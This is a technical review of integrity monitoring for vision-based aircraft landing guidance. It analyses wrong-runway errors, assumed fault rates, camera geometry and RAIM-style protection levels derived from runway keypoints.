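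The protection level doesn't reveal the error either, because the system computes it from the false position, where the geometry is the same as on a genuine approach to the left runway. The system might report a protection level of a few metres while the position is wrong by 300 m. The autopilot would steer right to correct the apparent error and line the aircraft up accurately with the wrong runway.

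Extra keypoints on the same runway, such as its touchdown markings, would not help, because they are displaced by the same 300 m. The estimated orientation is correct, so comparing it with the inertial system would not reveal the error. If the right runway is shorter, the residual test might eventually detect it. For example, if that runway is the same width but only 2,700 m long, its far end appears less than 2 pixels wider than expected at a distance of 5 km, but more than 7 pixels wider at 1 km. The aircraft covers those 4 km in about a minute and spends most of that time on the wrong path.

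An independent position would reveal the error much earlier. Thys and colleagues suggest using one to limit where in the image the system looks for the runway. With a satellite position, the system could easily distinguish between two runways 300 m apart, but interference with satellite signals is one of the main reasons for using a camera. An inertial system that drifts by one nautical mile per hour accumulates about 150 m of error in five minutes. That would still be accurate enough to distinguish between these runways if the last satellite fix was recent and correct, but perhaps not between two that are closer together.

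The image itself contains other clues, including the painted runway number and a second runway. Choate and Rife (2026), in *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement*, note that airfield markings often repeat and so can be matched to the wrong place. Their method for taxiing aircraft compares patches of ground imagery with a satellite photograph at 441 possible shifts. Several good matches indicate that the position is ambiguous. A landing system could likewise withhold its position until it has ruled out the other runway. However, they tested their method on phone pictures of a university football field, not at an airport or on images taken during an approach.

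### Where the assumed fault rates come from

Published fault rates for vision are all close to one in 10,000, but they don't all measure the same thing. Thys and colleagues take a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for vision observations from *An Effective Integrity Monitoring Scheme for GNSS/INS/Vision Integration*, a 2022 paper by Jiang, Li and colleagues that gives self-driving cars as an example of a safety-critical use. Thys and colleagues assume that a failure lasts for the whole approach, so the figure becomes 10⁻⁴ per approach, and they then adopt 1.6×10⁻⁴ to be slightly more cautious. If each failure lasted only three seconds, a 10⁻⁴ probability of being wrong at any given moment would mean about 5×10⁻³ failures per approach.

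The figure of 1.6×10⁻⁴ may also have been chosen partly for convenience. If Thys and colleagues reserve 1.6×10⁻⁷ of the permitted risk for vision faults, the monitor is allowed to miss exactly one fault in a thousand. (Their article prints this share as 1.6×10⁻⁸, but the shares add up to their total of 2×10⁻⁷ only if it is 1.6×10⁻⁷.) They acknowledge that the estimate is weak and that vision lacks the decades of operational experience behind satellite navigation.

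Bruvik and colleagues use a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per keypoint to demonstrate their method and do not cite a source for it. With four independent corners, the probability that an image contains at least one fault is about 4×10⁻⁴. The agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence that their figures are right, because neither obtained its rate by counting failures. A small test could not have confirmed the rate either. Valentin and colleagues' 1,261 validation images contain 5,044 corners, so at 10⁻⁴ per keypoint they would contain half a fault on average.

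The probability of mistaking a parallel runway for the right one is zero at an airport with one runway and could be high at an airport with two similar ones. For now, 10⁻⁴ is better understood as a target that a developer would have to show is met for each kind of fault separately.

### Who has to prove what

A neural network's wrong output can be classified in three ways, each requiring different evidence. If it counts as an equipment failure, the manufacturer has to show that it is rare enough. Thys and colleagues treat sensor failures as random and independent, so redundancy can reduce their probability to about 10⁻⁹ per approach. This works for broken cameras but not for a network's mistakes, because three copies of the same network processing nearly the same scene may well all fail together.

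A design error is present from the day the system enters service. The best argument for classing a network's mistakes as design errors is that the same image produces the same wrong answer every time, and retraining may remove it. The developer would then have to show that the design and training were adequate, instead of quoting a hardware failure rate, but it is unclear what would count as adequate. Choate and Rife say they avoid neural networks in their own system because aviation has no certification process for machine learning yet.

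A vision guidance failure could be classed as an environmental fault because the trigger often lies outside the aircraft. A network that works in diffuse light may fail when the sun is low, and the navigation monitor then has to detect the error. But a better network might have worked in the same light, so this classification could let a supplier attribute a weak network's errors to the environment.

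Thys and colleagues list a landmark from the wrong runway as an environmental fault. That classification seems wrong when the weather is clear, both runways look normal and the network has located every corner correctly. The fault is then in a selection rule that ignores the aircraft's expected position, which an engineer could fix. Calling the fault environmental also makes the navigation monitor responsible for detecting it, which the monitor can't do if it relies only on a residual test.

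Classifying each mistake by its cause may be less useful than dividing up the evidence. For operating conditions $c$ that do not overlap, such as low sun on a wet runway or a clear view of two parallel runways, the probability of an undetected wrong output per approach is

$$P = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid c)\,P(\text{missed} \mid \text{wrong}, c)$$

Airports and weather services can supply data on how often a condition occurs, the network's developer can test how often the network gives a dangerously wrong output in that condition, and the monitor's designer has to justify the rate at which the monitor misses those errors. Suppose low sun on a wet runway occurs in 1% of approaches, the network gives a dangerously wrong output in one of every 500 of those, and the monitor misses one error in 100. Multiplying these rates gives 2×10⁻⁷ per approach, so this condition alone would account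 for all the integrity risk allowed for Category I.

With identical parallel runways, a residual test would miss almost every selection of the wrong runway, so the third factor is close to one. At an airport where such runways are in view on every approach, the developer would have to show that the network selects the wrong one less than once in five million approaches, or add a position source that can distinguish the two runways.

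## From image error to position error: evidence from geometry

How many pixels of keypoint error are dangerous depends on the distance to the runway. If a network places the near corners 15 pixels too low, the computed height is wrong by about 10 m at 5 km, but by only 1 m at 500 m. These figures follow from the camera geometry and hold for any network, so an engineer can calculate them without test data.

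### Position error when the attitude is known

A pinhole camera scales every point by its distance. In the form that Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, use, a point that is $d$ metres ahead of the camera, $Y$ to the right and $Z$ above it appears at the pixel coordinates

$$u = f\,\frac{Y}{d}, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Z}{d}$$

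Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulated has a 25 mm lens and 3.4-micrometre pixels, so $f$ is about 7,350.

Suppose the inertial system supplies the camera's exact attitude (its roll, pitch and yaw) and the threshold is a distance $R$ ahead. If the network shifts both near corners by $\delta u$ pixels sideways or $\delta v$ pixels vertically, the lateral and height errors are

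$$\delta y = \frac{R}{f}\,\delta u, \qquad \delta h = \frac{R}{f}\,\delta v$$

The distance can come from the runway's apparent width, $w = fW/R$, where $W$ is the real width. A width error of $\delta w$ pixels then causes an along-track error of

$$\delta R = -\frac{R^2}{fW}\,\delta w$$

Lateral and height errors therefore grow in proportion to range, but along-track error grows with its square. For a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, the results are these:

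| Distance to threshold | Apparent width | Lateral or height error per pixel | Along-track error per pixel of width | Lateral or height error from 0.1° of attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 74 px | 0.68 m | 68 m | 8.7 m |
| 3 km | 123 px | 0.41 m | 24 m | 5.2 m |
| 2 km | 184 px | 0.27 m | 11 m | 3.5 m |
| 1 km | 368 px | 0.14 m | 2.7 m | 1.7 m |
| 500 m | 735 px | 0.07 m | 0.7 m | 0.9 m |
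| 200 m | 1,840 px | 0.03 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| At the threshold, far corners only | 123 px | 0.41 m | 24 m | 5.2 m |

The last row repeats the 3 km row because the near corners are out of view by then and the far corners are 3 km away.

### From along-track error to height error

On a 3-degree path, the correct height changes by 0.052 m for every metre of distance. If an altimeter supplies the height and the camera supplies the distance, an along-track error of 68 m makes the aircraft appear 3.6 m too high or too low. At 1 km, a one-pixel error in width causes a height error of only 0.14 m.

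This conversion is too pessimistic when the height and distance both come from the same image. With a known attitude, the camera measures the angle down to the threshold accurately, so an overestimate of distance comes with a proportional overestimate of height, and the resulting position error is nearly parallel to the approach path. For example, at 2 km on a path that crosses the threshold at 15 m, a linear least-squares calculation with independent errors of 1 pixel standard deviation in all eight corner coordinates gives standard deviations of 10 m along-track and 0.60 m in height, but only 0.18 m for the deviation from the path. A vertical protection level that ignores this correlation is larger than an autopilot following the path needs.

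### Attitude, mounting and survey errors

One pixel of this camera covers about 0.008 degrees, so an attitude error of 0.1 degrees has the same effect as shifting every keypoint by 13 pixels, at any range. This shift is probably larger than the keypoint noise of a good network.

The table gives the effect on the near corners only. A solver that fits all four corners and treats the attitude as exact can produce much larger errors. A pitch error also shifts the far corners by 13 pixels, and the solver can fit this shift only by moving the computed position upwards and backwards. At 1 km, a pitch error of 0.1 degrees causes a height error of 3.3 m and an along-track error of 20 m. At 2 km, the errors are 8.4 m and 77 m, although they partly cancel and leave the aircraft 4.4 m off the path.

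According to *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, the landing system needs a camera-to-aircraft calibration to convert the camera's position into the aircraft's. An error of a few centimetres in the camera's location on the airframe shifts the position estimate by the same amount, which is harmless. An error in the camera's mounting angle acts like an attitude error whenever the attitude comes from the inertial system.

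A survey error that shifts the whole runway shifts the estimated position by the same amount, but an error in the runway's width causes a distance error that grows with range. If the published width of a 50 m runway is wrong by 10 cm, the estimated distance is wrong by 0.2%, or 10 m at 5 km. A mismatch of definitions would be worse. If the database gives the edges of the pavement but the network finds painted lines half a metre inside them, the distance is wrong by 2%, or 100 m at 5 km, on every approach.

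Published results suggest that such errors matter in practice. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* tested a solver on 1,000 images from LARD, a public dataset of runway images. With the corners the network predicted, the median position error was 5.9% of the distance, or about 201 m. With the labelled corners, it was 2.2%, or about 70 m. Reproducing the labels perfectly would have removed only about two-thirds of the median error. The rest could come from the labels, the runway coordinates or the camera model.

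### Attitude estimated from the same image

When the aircraft climbs, the runway moves down the image, and the same happens when the nose pitches up. The only difference is that pitch moves the near and far corners by about the same amount, while a climb moves the near ones further. If the solver has to estimate pitch as well, it can therefore get the height only from the vertical separation $s$ between the two ends of the runway. For a runway of length $L$,

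$$h = \frac{s\,R\,(R+L)}{f\,L}$$

An error of one pixel in $s$ changes the height by 0.18 m at 1 km and by 1.8 m at 5 km. The equation also contains $R$, so distance errors now affect the height. At 5 km on the approach path, an along-track error of 68 m adds 6 m of height error.

Yaw and lateral offset are hard to separate for the same reason. Roll makes this worse, because rolling the camera by an angle $\varphi$ moves the runway in the image almost exactly as a sideways displacement of $h\varphi$ would. At 5 km, 1 pixel of noise leaves the roll uncertain by about 0.9 degrees, which at a height of $h = 277$ m corresponds to a lateral error of more than 4 m.

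These are the standard deviations for 1 pixel of independent noise in each coordinate of the four corners, with the attitude either known exactly or estimated from the image:

| Distance | Lateral: known / estimated | Height: known / estimated | Along-track: known / estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.41 / 4.9 m | 2.0 / 8.3 m | 39 / 90 m |
| 2 km | 0.18 / 0.97 m | 0.60 / 1.4 m | 10 / 15 m |
| 1 km | 0.09 / 0.31 m | 0.24 / 0.37 m | 3.4 / 3.8 m |
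| 500 m | 0.05 / 0.11 m | 0.09 / 0.12 m | 0.9 / 1.0 m |

Along-track error also grows when the attitude is unknown. Moving forward shifts the near corners down the image and spreads them apart, and the solver can use both effects only if it knows the attitude. Bruvik and colleagues likewise note that forward motion and pitch cause almost identical pixel motion when the camera looks straight at the runway. The advantage of a known attitude is even larger for bounds that include faults.

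However, no inertial system supplies an exact attitude. At 2 km, a pitch error of about 0.014 degrees cancels the whole advantage in height. A roll error matters less, since 0.1 degrees shifts the position sideways by only 0.2 m. It therefore seems better to give the solver the inertial attitude as another measurement, with its own uncertainty, than to treat it as exact. Fixing the attitude is most useful when corners are missing, because the solver then needs only two keypoints to find the position.

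A fixed attitude also makes shared keypoint errors more harmful. Valentin and colleagues simulated 300 random camera positions, 4 to 6 km from a runway 60 m wide, solving for position alone and giving the corner errors a correlation of 0.7. When the solver treated the errors as independent, it underestimated the uncertainty. If the attitude is fixed, a shift shared by all corners has to become a position error, whereas if the solver also estimates the attitude, most of the shift goes into pitch and yaw. Fixing the attitude therefore looks more accurate when noise is independent, but it makes the position estimate more vulnerable to glare or blur that displaces all the corners together.

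### Permitted pixel error

The same equations give the pixel error that would cause a position error equal to the alert limit. In the table, the lateral and height columns apply when the attitude is exact and both near corners have the same error. The last column applies when the attitude comes from the image, and gives the error in apparent width that would cause a 10 m height error.

| Distance | Lateral limit 40 m | Vertical limit 50 m | Vertical limit 20 m | Vertical limit 10 m | Width error causing 10 m of height error |
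|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 59 px | 74 px | 29 px | 15 px | 1.6 px |
| 2 km | 147 px | 184 px | 74 px | 37 px | 11 px |
| 1 km | 294 px | 368 px | 147 px | 74 px | 44 px |
| 500 m | 588 px | 735 px | 294 px | 147 px | 156 px |

Near the Category I decision height, which the aircraft reaches about 1 km out, even the 10 m limit allows large pixel errors. But at 5 km, an attitude error of 0.1 degrees causes 13 pixels of the 15-pixel error permitted. If the attitude comes from the image instead, the network has to measure a runway 74 pixels wide to within 1.6 pixels.

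These limits apply to the total error, so ordinary noise has to be much smaller. Dividing the 10 m vertical limit by the SBAS factor of 5.33 gives a maximum standard deviation equivalent to 14 pixels at 1 km and 2.8 pixels at 5 km, before any allowance for attitude errors or faults.

The Category I tolerance for an ILS glide path is an angle, so it would permit about 29 pixels of error at any distance, twice what the 10 m limit permits at 5 km.

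### Close to the threshold

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel image. With the camera pointing horizontally along the runway, the runway's near corners leave an image of this size about 100 m before the threshold. An airliner covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds. If a crosswind makes the nose point 10 degrees to one side, one corner leaves the image about 270 m before the threshold. In Category I, the pilot has taken over by then, so losing the corners matters mainly for automatic landings.

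If the solver has only the far corners left, the errors return to their 3 km values. An attitude error of 0.1 degrees then causes a height error of about 5 m when the aircraft should be 15 m above the runway.

The runway edges remain visible for longer than the corners. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) trains a network to predict the edges and other runway lines as well as the corners. Its 6,730 training images, which run from 6 km before the threshold to 1 km past it, show on average 85% of the corners and 94% of the lines.

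The edges give the height in a different way. If they make angles of $\alpha_L$ and $\alpha_R$ with the vertical direction in the image, then

$$\tan\alpha_L + \tan\alpha_R = \frac{W}{h}$$

At a height of 15 m, errors of 0.1 degrees in both angles change the computed height by at most 6 cm. Small pitch and yaw errors hardly affect the angles, so at this stage the edges are much better than the far corners for estimating height. But the edges contain no information about distance, because they look the same from anywhere along a line parallel to the runway. Fritsch and colleagues acknowledge that the two edges and the centreline are not enough to determine a full pose, and they did not measure how much the lines improve position accuracy.

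With real detectors, position error may not keep shrinking until the runway corners disappear from the image, as it should according to the geometry. In *A Robust and Real-time Visual-Inertial Pose Estimation for Fixed-wing Aircraft Landing*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues used a conventional line detector, rather than a neural network, on flight data from a small Chinese airliner. Position errors stayed within 1 m at heights between 40 and 90 m but fluctuated at lower heights. As the runway grew in the image, more unrelated lines appeared and the detector located the corners less reliably.

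Adding surveyed points did not reduce the distance error at 60 feet, which was 1.75% with 8 points and 2.65% with 16. Yu and colleagues projected the points into the image using inertial data and then corrected them by the offset of the detected corners, rather than detecting them all separately. An error in the corners therefore affected every point, and the extra points added little independent information.

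*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations* also found that position estimates failed more easily at close range. It rotated images to imitate aircraft roll and searched for the most damaging angle. At distances below 2,600 m, allowing about 15 degrees of roll made more than 90% of the images fail, compared with about 30 degrees farther out. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway or the position error exceeded 1,000 m, a threshold far too lenient for landing. Rotating a camera about its own axis does not change its position, and a solver with correct corners could recover the angle, so the failures probably come from the network. This suggests that pixel errors measured on level images may not hold when the aircraft banks.

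### Where the linear equations fail

Underestimating the runway's width in pixels causes a larger distance error than overestimating it by the same amount. At 5 km, a runway that appears 10 pixels too narrow seems 790 m too far away, while one that appears 10 pixels too wide seems 600 m too close. The linear formula gives 680 m in both directions. For errors of 1 pixel, the difference between the two directions is negligible.

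Near the runway, the problem is error in the position around which the solver linearises. If that position is wrong by 10 m when the corners are 100 m away, the lateral and height sensitivities are wrong by about 10%.

Position is harder to estimate at low approach angles, even at long range. At 5 km on the normal path, the two ends of the runway are 153 pixels apart vertically. At an approach angle of 1 degree, they are only 48 pixels apart, and the standard deviation of the along-track error with a known attitude rises from 39 to 75 m. In 2024, Valentin and colleagues warned that the solution becomes very sensitive to small image errors at low altitude, but found that standard solvers typically work from about 1 degree upwards. Bruvik and colleagues solve for the logarithms of distance and height, which prevents the solver from placing the aircraft beyond the threshold or underground.

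The 2024 simulation also tested the linear calculation against two slower methods that build up the error distribution from hundreds of samples. With Gaussian noise, all three gave realistic uncertainties. When a quarter of the errors had three times the usual standard deviation, only the linear method's uncertainties were unrealistic. This is good evidence that linearisation works for Gaussian errors at 4 to 6 km, but none of the 300 positions tested was close to the runway.

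The linear method took 0.4 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the sampling methods took between 53 and 311 milliseconds. At ten frames per second, most of the sampling runs would be too slow to use in flight. A developer could still use the sampling methods on the ground, over the whole range of approach positions, to find where the linear bound is too small.

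## Protection levels for camera-based positioning: evidence from derivation and simulation

Camera geometry determines how a known pixel error translates into a position error. In flight the pixel errors are unknown, so a protection level has to cover ordinary noise and any fault that the consistency check might miss. Researchers have calculated such bounds for a small drone, a car and, in 2026, an aircraft approaching a runway.

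### Earlier bounds for a drone and a car

Robotics software often bounds a position error by three standard deviations, which contains a Gaussian error 99.7% of the time. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019) tested this bound on five EuRoC dataset flights of a small drone in a machine hall, where a laser tracker had recorded its true position. The software located the drone by matching features in stereo images to a map. With an assumed noise of 1 pixel, the bound contained the error along one axis in only 22% to 54% of frames, depending on the flight.

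Li and Waslander's bound adapts RAIM, which assumes that at most one satellite is faulty. Visual features fail far more often, and they note that more than 10% of them can be wrong. So the software first removes the feature least consistent with the others, repeating until the remaining features pass a residual test. It then assumes that at most one wrong feature is left, finds the largest position error that feature could cause without failing the test, and adds three standard deviations for noise. This bound contained the error in about 85% of frames on the worst flight and about 95% on the other four.

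That is a large improvement, but still far from an aviation requirement. It also depends on a noise level the researchers chose. When they assumed 1.5 or 2 pixels instead of 1, coverage rose to about 95% on the worst flight and nearly 100% on the others, mainly because every bound became wider. They suspected map errors on the worst flight, where the error fell from 32 mm to 11 mm when they measured it against a map the software had built itself. The bound does not allow for map errors, so it would not account for errors in a runway survey either.

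*Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (Gupta and Gao, 2021) describes a way to compute protection levels without a list of faults. A neural network compares a camera image with a laser-scanned map of the streets and estimates how far the car's assumed position is from the true one, along with a covariance. To assess the network's reliability, the method runs it from 24 other assumed positions, each up to 1 m away in every direction. It subtracts these known displacements from the results, and the 24 estimates should then agree. The method gives less weight to outliers, combines the estimates into a mixture of Gaussians and calculates the protection level from the tails.

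The method was tested on a driving sequence from the KITTI dataset not used for training, with a permitted risk of 1%. With the network's covariance alone, the error exceeded the bound in about 5% of cases laterally and along the road, and in 2% to 3% vertically. Adding the 24 comparisons reduced all three rates to about 1% or less. This is good evidence that a network's own covariance can understate its error, and that the comparisons correct for this at this level of risk.

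The tests have too few samples to verify a risk far below 1%. Gupta and Gao plotted 15,000 samples, in which a 1% failure rate produces about 150 failures, enough to check the rate. At the Category I risk of 2×10⁻⁷, the same number of samples would contain 0.003 failures on average. They could still calculate a bound for that risk, and with a single Gaussian it would be only about twice as wide, but the data couldn't show whether the tails have the assumed shape. The 24 answers also come from one network processing one image, so if a misleading scene makes them all wrong in the same way, they agree and the bound stays small.

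With alert limits of 0.85 m laterally and 1.50 m along the road, the bounds were already wide enough to cause many false alarms. By a weighted measure, 47% of lateral alarms and 40% of along-road alarms were false.

### From keypoints to a protection level

Bruvik and colleagues return to an explicit list of faults and derive a protection level for runway keypoints using the same steps as residual-based RAIM. The derivation needs only a pixel position and a covariance for each keypoint, so it doesn't depend on how the network works.

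The first step linearises the PnP problem around the estimated pose. Each keypoint gives two equations, which state how many pixels it would move horizontally and vertically for a small change in each pose parameter. The next step, called whitening, divides every pixel mismatch by its predicted standard deviation, so a mismatch of 3 pixels counts as 2 if the network predicted a standard deviation of 1.5. (If the errors are correlated in a known way, a matrix takes the place of this division.) The result is

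$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{H}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{A}_S\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_S$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ contains the whitened mismatches, $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the error in the pose, $\mathbf{H}$ is the whitened geometry matrix and $\mathbf{v}$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The set $S$ contains the faulty keypoints, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_S$ holds their unknown displacements, and $\mathbf{A}_S$ places those displacements in the right rows. This is the linear model used in satellite navigation, with pixels in place of ranges, except that a faulty keypoint corrupts two measurements where a faulty satellite corrupts one.

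The calculation then needs a prior for every fault hypothesis. If each of $n$ keypoints fails independently with probability $p$, then

$$P(H_S) = p^{|S|}(1-p)^{\,n-|S|}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of faulty keypoints. The remaining keypoints must be able to determine the pose without the faulty ones. With $m$ unknowns, that requires

$$2(n-|S|) \ge m$$

Four corners and six unknowns therefore allow for only one faulty corner.

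Bruvik and colleagues divide the integrity budget equally between noise and faults because there are no measured fault statistics on which to base a better split. Their simulation uses a total budget of 10⁻⁵, which leaves 5×10⁻⁶ for faults, and a fault probability $p$ of 10⁻⁴ per corner. The chance that exactly one of the four corners is faulty is about 4×10⁻⁴, so the residual test may miss at most one such fault in 80.

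A faulty corner can move in any direction in the image. For each pose parameter $j$, the algorithm finds the direction that causes the largest pose error per unit of residual:

$$g_{S,j} = \max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}_S}\frac{|\mathbf{e}_j^\top\mathbf{H}^\dagger\mathbf{A}_S\boldsymbol{\delta}_S|}{\lVert(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{H}\mathbf{H}^\dagger)\mathbf{A}_S\boldsymbol{\delta}_S\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{H}^\dagger = (\mathbf{H}^\top\mathbf{H})^{-1}\mathbf{H}^\top$$

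The vector $\mathbf{e}_j$ selects parameter $j$, and the ratio is the same slope as in RAIM. Its maximum has a closed-form expression, so the aircraft's computer doesn't have to search for it.

The size of the fault comes from the test's threshold. For a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ with two spare measurements, the threshold is a residual length of about 4.8. The algorithm then looks for the length $\lambda$ at which the test would miss exactly one fault in 80, which is about 7.0. The last step adds a margin for ordinary noise:

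$$PL_j = \left(\max_S g_{S,j}\right)\lambda + k\,\sigma_j$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of parameter $j$ without faults, and $k$ is about 4.6 for the noise half of the budget. Both terms are proportional to the pixel noise.

### The simulated approach

The simulation uses the four corners of a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, with independent Gaussian noise of 1 pixel in each coordinate. The table compares the Category I alert limits with the bounds that Bruvik and colleagues calculated at 2 km on a 3-degree path. The limits are from CAAP's *MC 38 16 Amendment to CAR ANS Part 6* (2023), a Philippine copy of ICAO's text, and the table uses the stricter limit of 10 m for height.

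| Direction | Full pose from the image | Attitude known | Category I alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along-track | over 700 m | below 140 m | 40 m (horizontal) |
| Across-track | 24–52 m | about 2.5 m | 40 m (horizontal) |
| Height | 24–52 m | about 6 m | 10 m |

The 700 m figure looks strange next to an ordinary along-track error of about 15 m, but a short calculation explains it. Suppose one of the near corners is faulty. The solver can then measure the runway's width only at the far end, 5 km away, where each pixel of width error changes the distance by 68 m. Two far corners with 1 pixel of noise each give a width error of about 1.4 pixels, or 96 m of distance. As with satellites, the slope is the standard deviation of the difference between the positions with and without the suspect measurement:

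$$g = \sqrt{96^2 - 15^2} \approx 95 \text{ m}$$

$$PL \approx 95 \times 7.0 + 4.6 \times 15 \approx 730 \text{ m}$$

The possible fault accounts for roughly nine-tenths of this bound. The bound is more than a third of the distance to the threshold, so large that the linear equations used to derive it may be inaccurate. Bruvik and colleagues say that the bound holds only to the extent that the linear approximation does.

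When the system has to estimate attitude from the camera alone, it fails the Category I vertical limit by a wide margin. Flying closer doesn't help enough, because the same equations still give a height bound of about 30 m at 1 km, close to where a Category I pilot would take over. Bruvik and colleagues attribute this to weak information about roll and yaw, whose protection levels stay above 4 degrees. An inertial system should measure both far more accurately, so there is little reason to ignore its data.

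With the attitude known, the across-track and height bounds fit within the limits. The along-track bound doesn't, and would still be about 76 m at 1 km. Whether this matters depends on the standard. A horizontal limit of 40 m, read literally, applies in every horizontal direction. But ILS beams guide aircraft without giving distance, so a vision standard could reasonably set a looser limit along the approach path than on deviation from it.

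More seriously, the 6 m bound treats the supplied attitude as exact. At this distance, a pitch error of 0.1 degrees causes a height error of 8.4 m, which is larger than the protection level. The simulation shows that inertial attitude could make camera guidance practical, but it doesn't yet show that 6 m is a safe bound. To show that, the calculation would have to include noise and faults in the attitude.

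### Adding keypoints

The first few extra keypoints reduce the bounds most, because the solver no longer has to rely on the far end of the runway when it discounts a near corner. At 1 km with the full pose unknown, the along-track bound falls from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20 and below 26 m with 30. After the first few additions, the noise term shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ and the fault term as $n^{-3/4}$. The fault term shrinks more slowly than the slope alone would suggest, because each spare measurement adds noise to the residual, which allows a larger fault to go undetected.

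These results are probably optimistic. Bruvik and colleagues place the extra keypoints along the runway edges and give each one independent noise of 1 pixel in both directions. Nothing marks a particular point along a plain edge, so a network could reach that precision along the edge only at painted markings or lights. The errors may not be independent either, as in the flight data of Yu and colleagues, where extra surveyed points did not improve the distance estimate.

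Extra keypoints also make multiple faults more likely. If each fails independently with a probability of 10⁻⁴, these are the probabilities that two or more fail in the same image:

| Keypoints | Two or more faulty | Compared with 2×10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6×10⁻⁸ | 30% |
| 7 | 2.1×10⁻⁷ | 105% |
| 20 | 1.9×10⁻⁶ | 9.5 times |
| 30 | 4.3×10⁻⁶ | 22 times |

With seven or more keypoints, a Category I system would have to monitor pairs of faults, which the geometry allows with five or more. Bruvik and colleagues find that monitoring pairs widens the bounds, but that the relative penalty shrinks as the number of keypoints grows. A system with 20 good keypoints would therefore be much better than one with four, as long as it uses the wider bounds for pairs of faults.

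### A smaller risk budget

The simulation's budget of 10⁻⁵ is 50 times looser than the 2×10⁻⁷ for Category I, but switching to the stricter budget enlarges all the bounds by only slightly less than a fifth. The residual test may then miss no more than one fault in about 5,700, which raises $\lambda$ from 7.0 to 8.3 for the full pose, while $k$ rises from 4.6 to 5.4. With the attitude known, the height bound at 2 km grows from about 6 m to between 7 and 8 m, still within the 10 m limit, but at 3 km it would be about 11 m.

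This works only because Gaussian tails fall quickly. The calculation assumes that the noise remains Gaussian at probabilities the simulation never tested. The published experiments calculate how the bounds vary with distance and the number of keypoints, but do not count how often simulated errors exceed those bounds.

The smaller budget matters much more for double faults. Four corners form six pairs, and each pair has a 10⁻⁸ probability of a double fault. When the attitude is unknown, the algorithm can't monitor these pairs and has to treat every double fault as dangerous. It subtracts their total probability of 6×10⁻⁸ from the budget before dividing up the rest. This total is 0.6% of a 10⁻⁵ budget but 30% of a 2×10⁻⁷ budget.

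The probability of double faults is 60 times the Category III budget of 10⁻⁹. Subtracting it leaves a negative budget, so no finite protection level exists, however precise the keypoints are. Double faults alone would use the whole budget at a fault rate of about 1.3×10⁻⁵ per keypoint, so the rate would have to be lower still to leave room for noise and single faults.

A known attitude removes this obstacle. Two good corners are then enough to solve for the three remaining unknowns, so the algorithm can monitor for faults in pairs of corners, and three or more simultaneous faults have a probability of only 4×10⁻¹² if they are independent. But the bound then has to allow for both near corners being wrong, in which case the position depends on the far corners alone. Even with the simulation's budget of 10⁻⁵, this raises the height bound at 2 km from about 6 m to about 18 m, well above the 10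 m limit. The increase is partly due to the method, which permits the same miss rate for a double fault as for a single fault, even though the single fault is 10,000 times more likely. A better allocation of miss rates could reduce the increase, but only if double faults are that rare.

### Faults with a common cause

Double faults are so rare in these calculations because faults are assumed to be independent, but a single mistake can move two corners, as in the 184 m example from Valentin and colleagues.

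The assumed fault rate implies that about one image in 2,500 contains a faulty corner. If one in 2,000 of those faults also displaces a second corner, the probability of a double fault is 2×10⁻⁷, which equals the entire Category I budget. If 1% do, the probability is 20 times the budget. Even 1% seems low for faults such as glare, blur or a misread runway edge, which tend to affect neighbouring corners. Mistaking a parallel runway for the intended one displaces all four corners at once, and the residual test then has nothing to detect.

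Common causes also limit the benefit of monitoring pairs. Squaring the single-corner fault rate assumes that corners fail independently, so it would be more accurate to add "both near corners" as a fault hypothesis with its own measured probability. The equations already allow this. If that probability were similar to the single-fault rate, though, the result at 2 km with the attitude known would be close to the 18 m above.

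The period that the probabilities cover also matters, because the algorithm judges one image at a time and the Category I budget applies to a whole approach. If double faults occurred independently in each of the 1,500 images of an approach, their probability per approach would be 9×10⁻⁵, or 450 times the budget. Real faults persist from image to image, which lowers this probability, but the size of the reduction depends on data that nobody has published for runway keypoints.

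Even the faults that the test detects are a problem, because each one triggers an alert. On the most favourable reading, where each corner's fault rate applies to a whole approach, alerts would interrupt about one approach in 2,500, five times the rate that Category I continuity permits. To meet that limit, the system would have to exclude the faulty corner and continue, which Bruvik and colleagues leave for future work. With four corners and an unknown attitude, exclusion would leave three corners and no spare measurements to check them.

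### Measurements still missing

Bruvik and colleagues say that using these bounds in operation would still require "bounding the deployed detector's per-keypoint fault rate and validating its uncertainty calibration". They plan to test the framework on real runway images from the LARD dataset, estimate the fault rate from how predictions fail, and build the monitor into a complete landing system.

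A calibrated fault rate and covariance would still leave out some errors. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* points out that lens calibration leaves a bias in every measurement, which integrity monitoring usually can't ignore, but the protection level formula has no term for it. With the attitude known, a bias of 1 pixel in every coordinate, in the worst combination, would shift the computed height at 2 km by about 1.3 m. A designer could add this to the 6 m bound without much loss, so bias looks like a smaller obstacle than common-cause faults. A keypoint fault rate also wouldn't cover a solver that converges on a wrong pose from good keypoints.

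Measuring these quantities requires images sorted by weather and light, with the true pixel position of every keypoint known. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PASS* that existing runway datasets such as LARD are inadequate for this because they consist mainly of separate images, without continuous inertial data or controlled disturbances. Their simulator generates stereo images and inertial measurements along a prescribed approach, and can vary the weather and sensor errors. Because the camera's true pose is known, a developer can subtract the true keypoint positions from the detected ones. PASS does not calculate a protection level.

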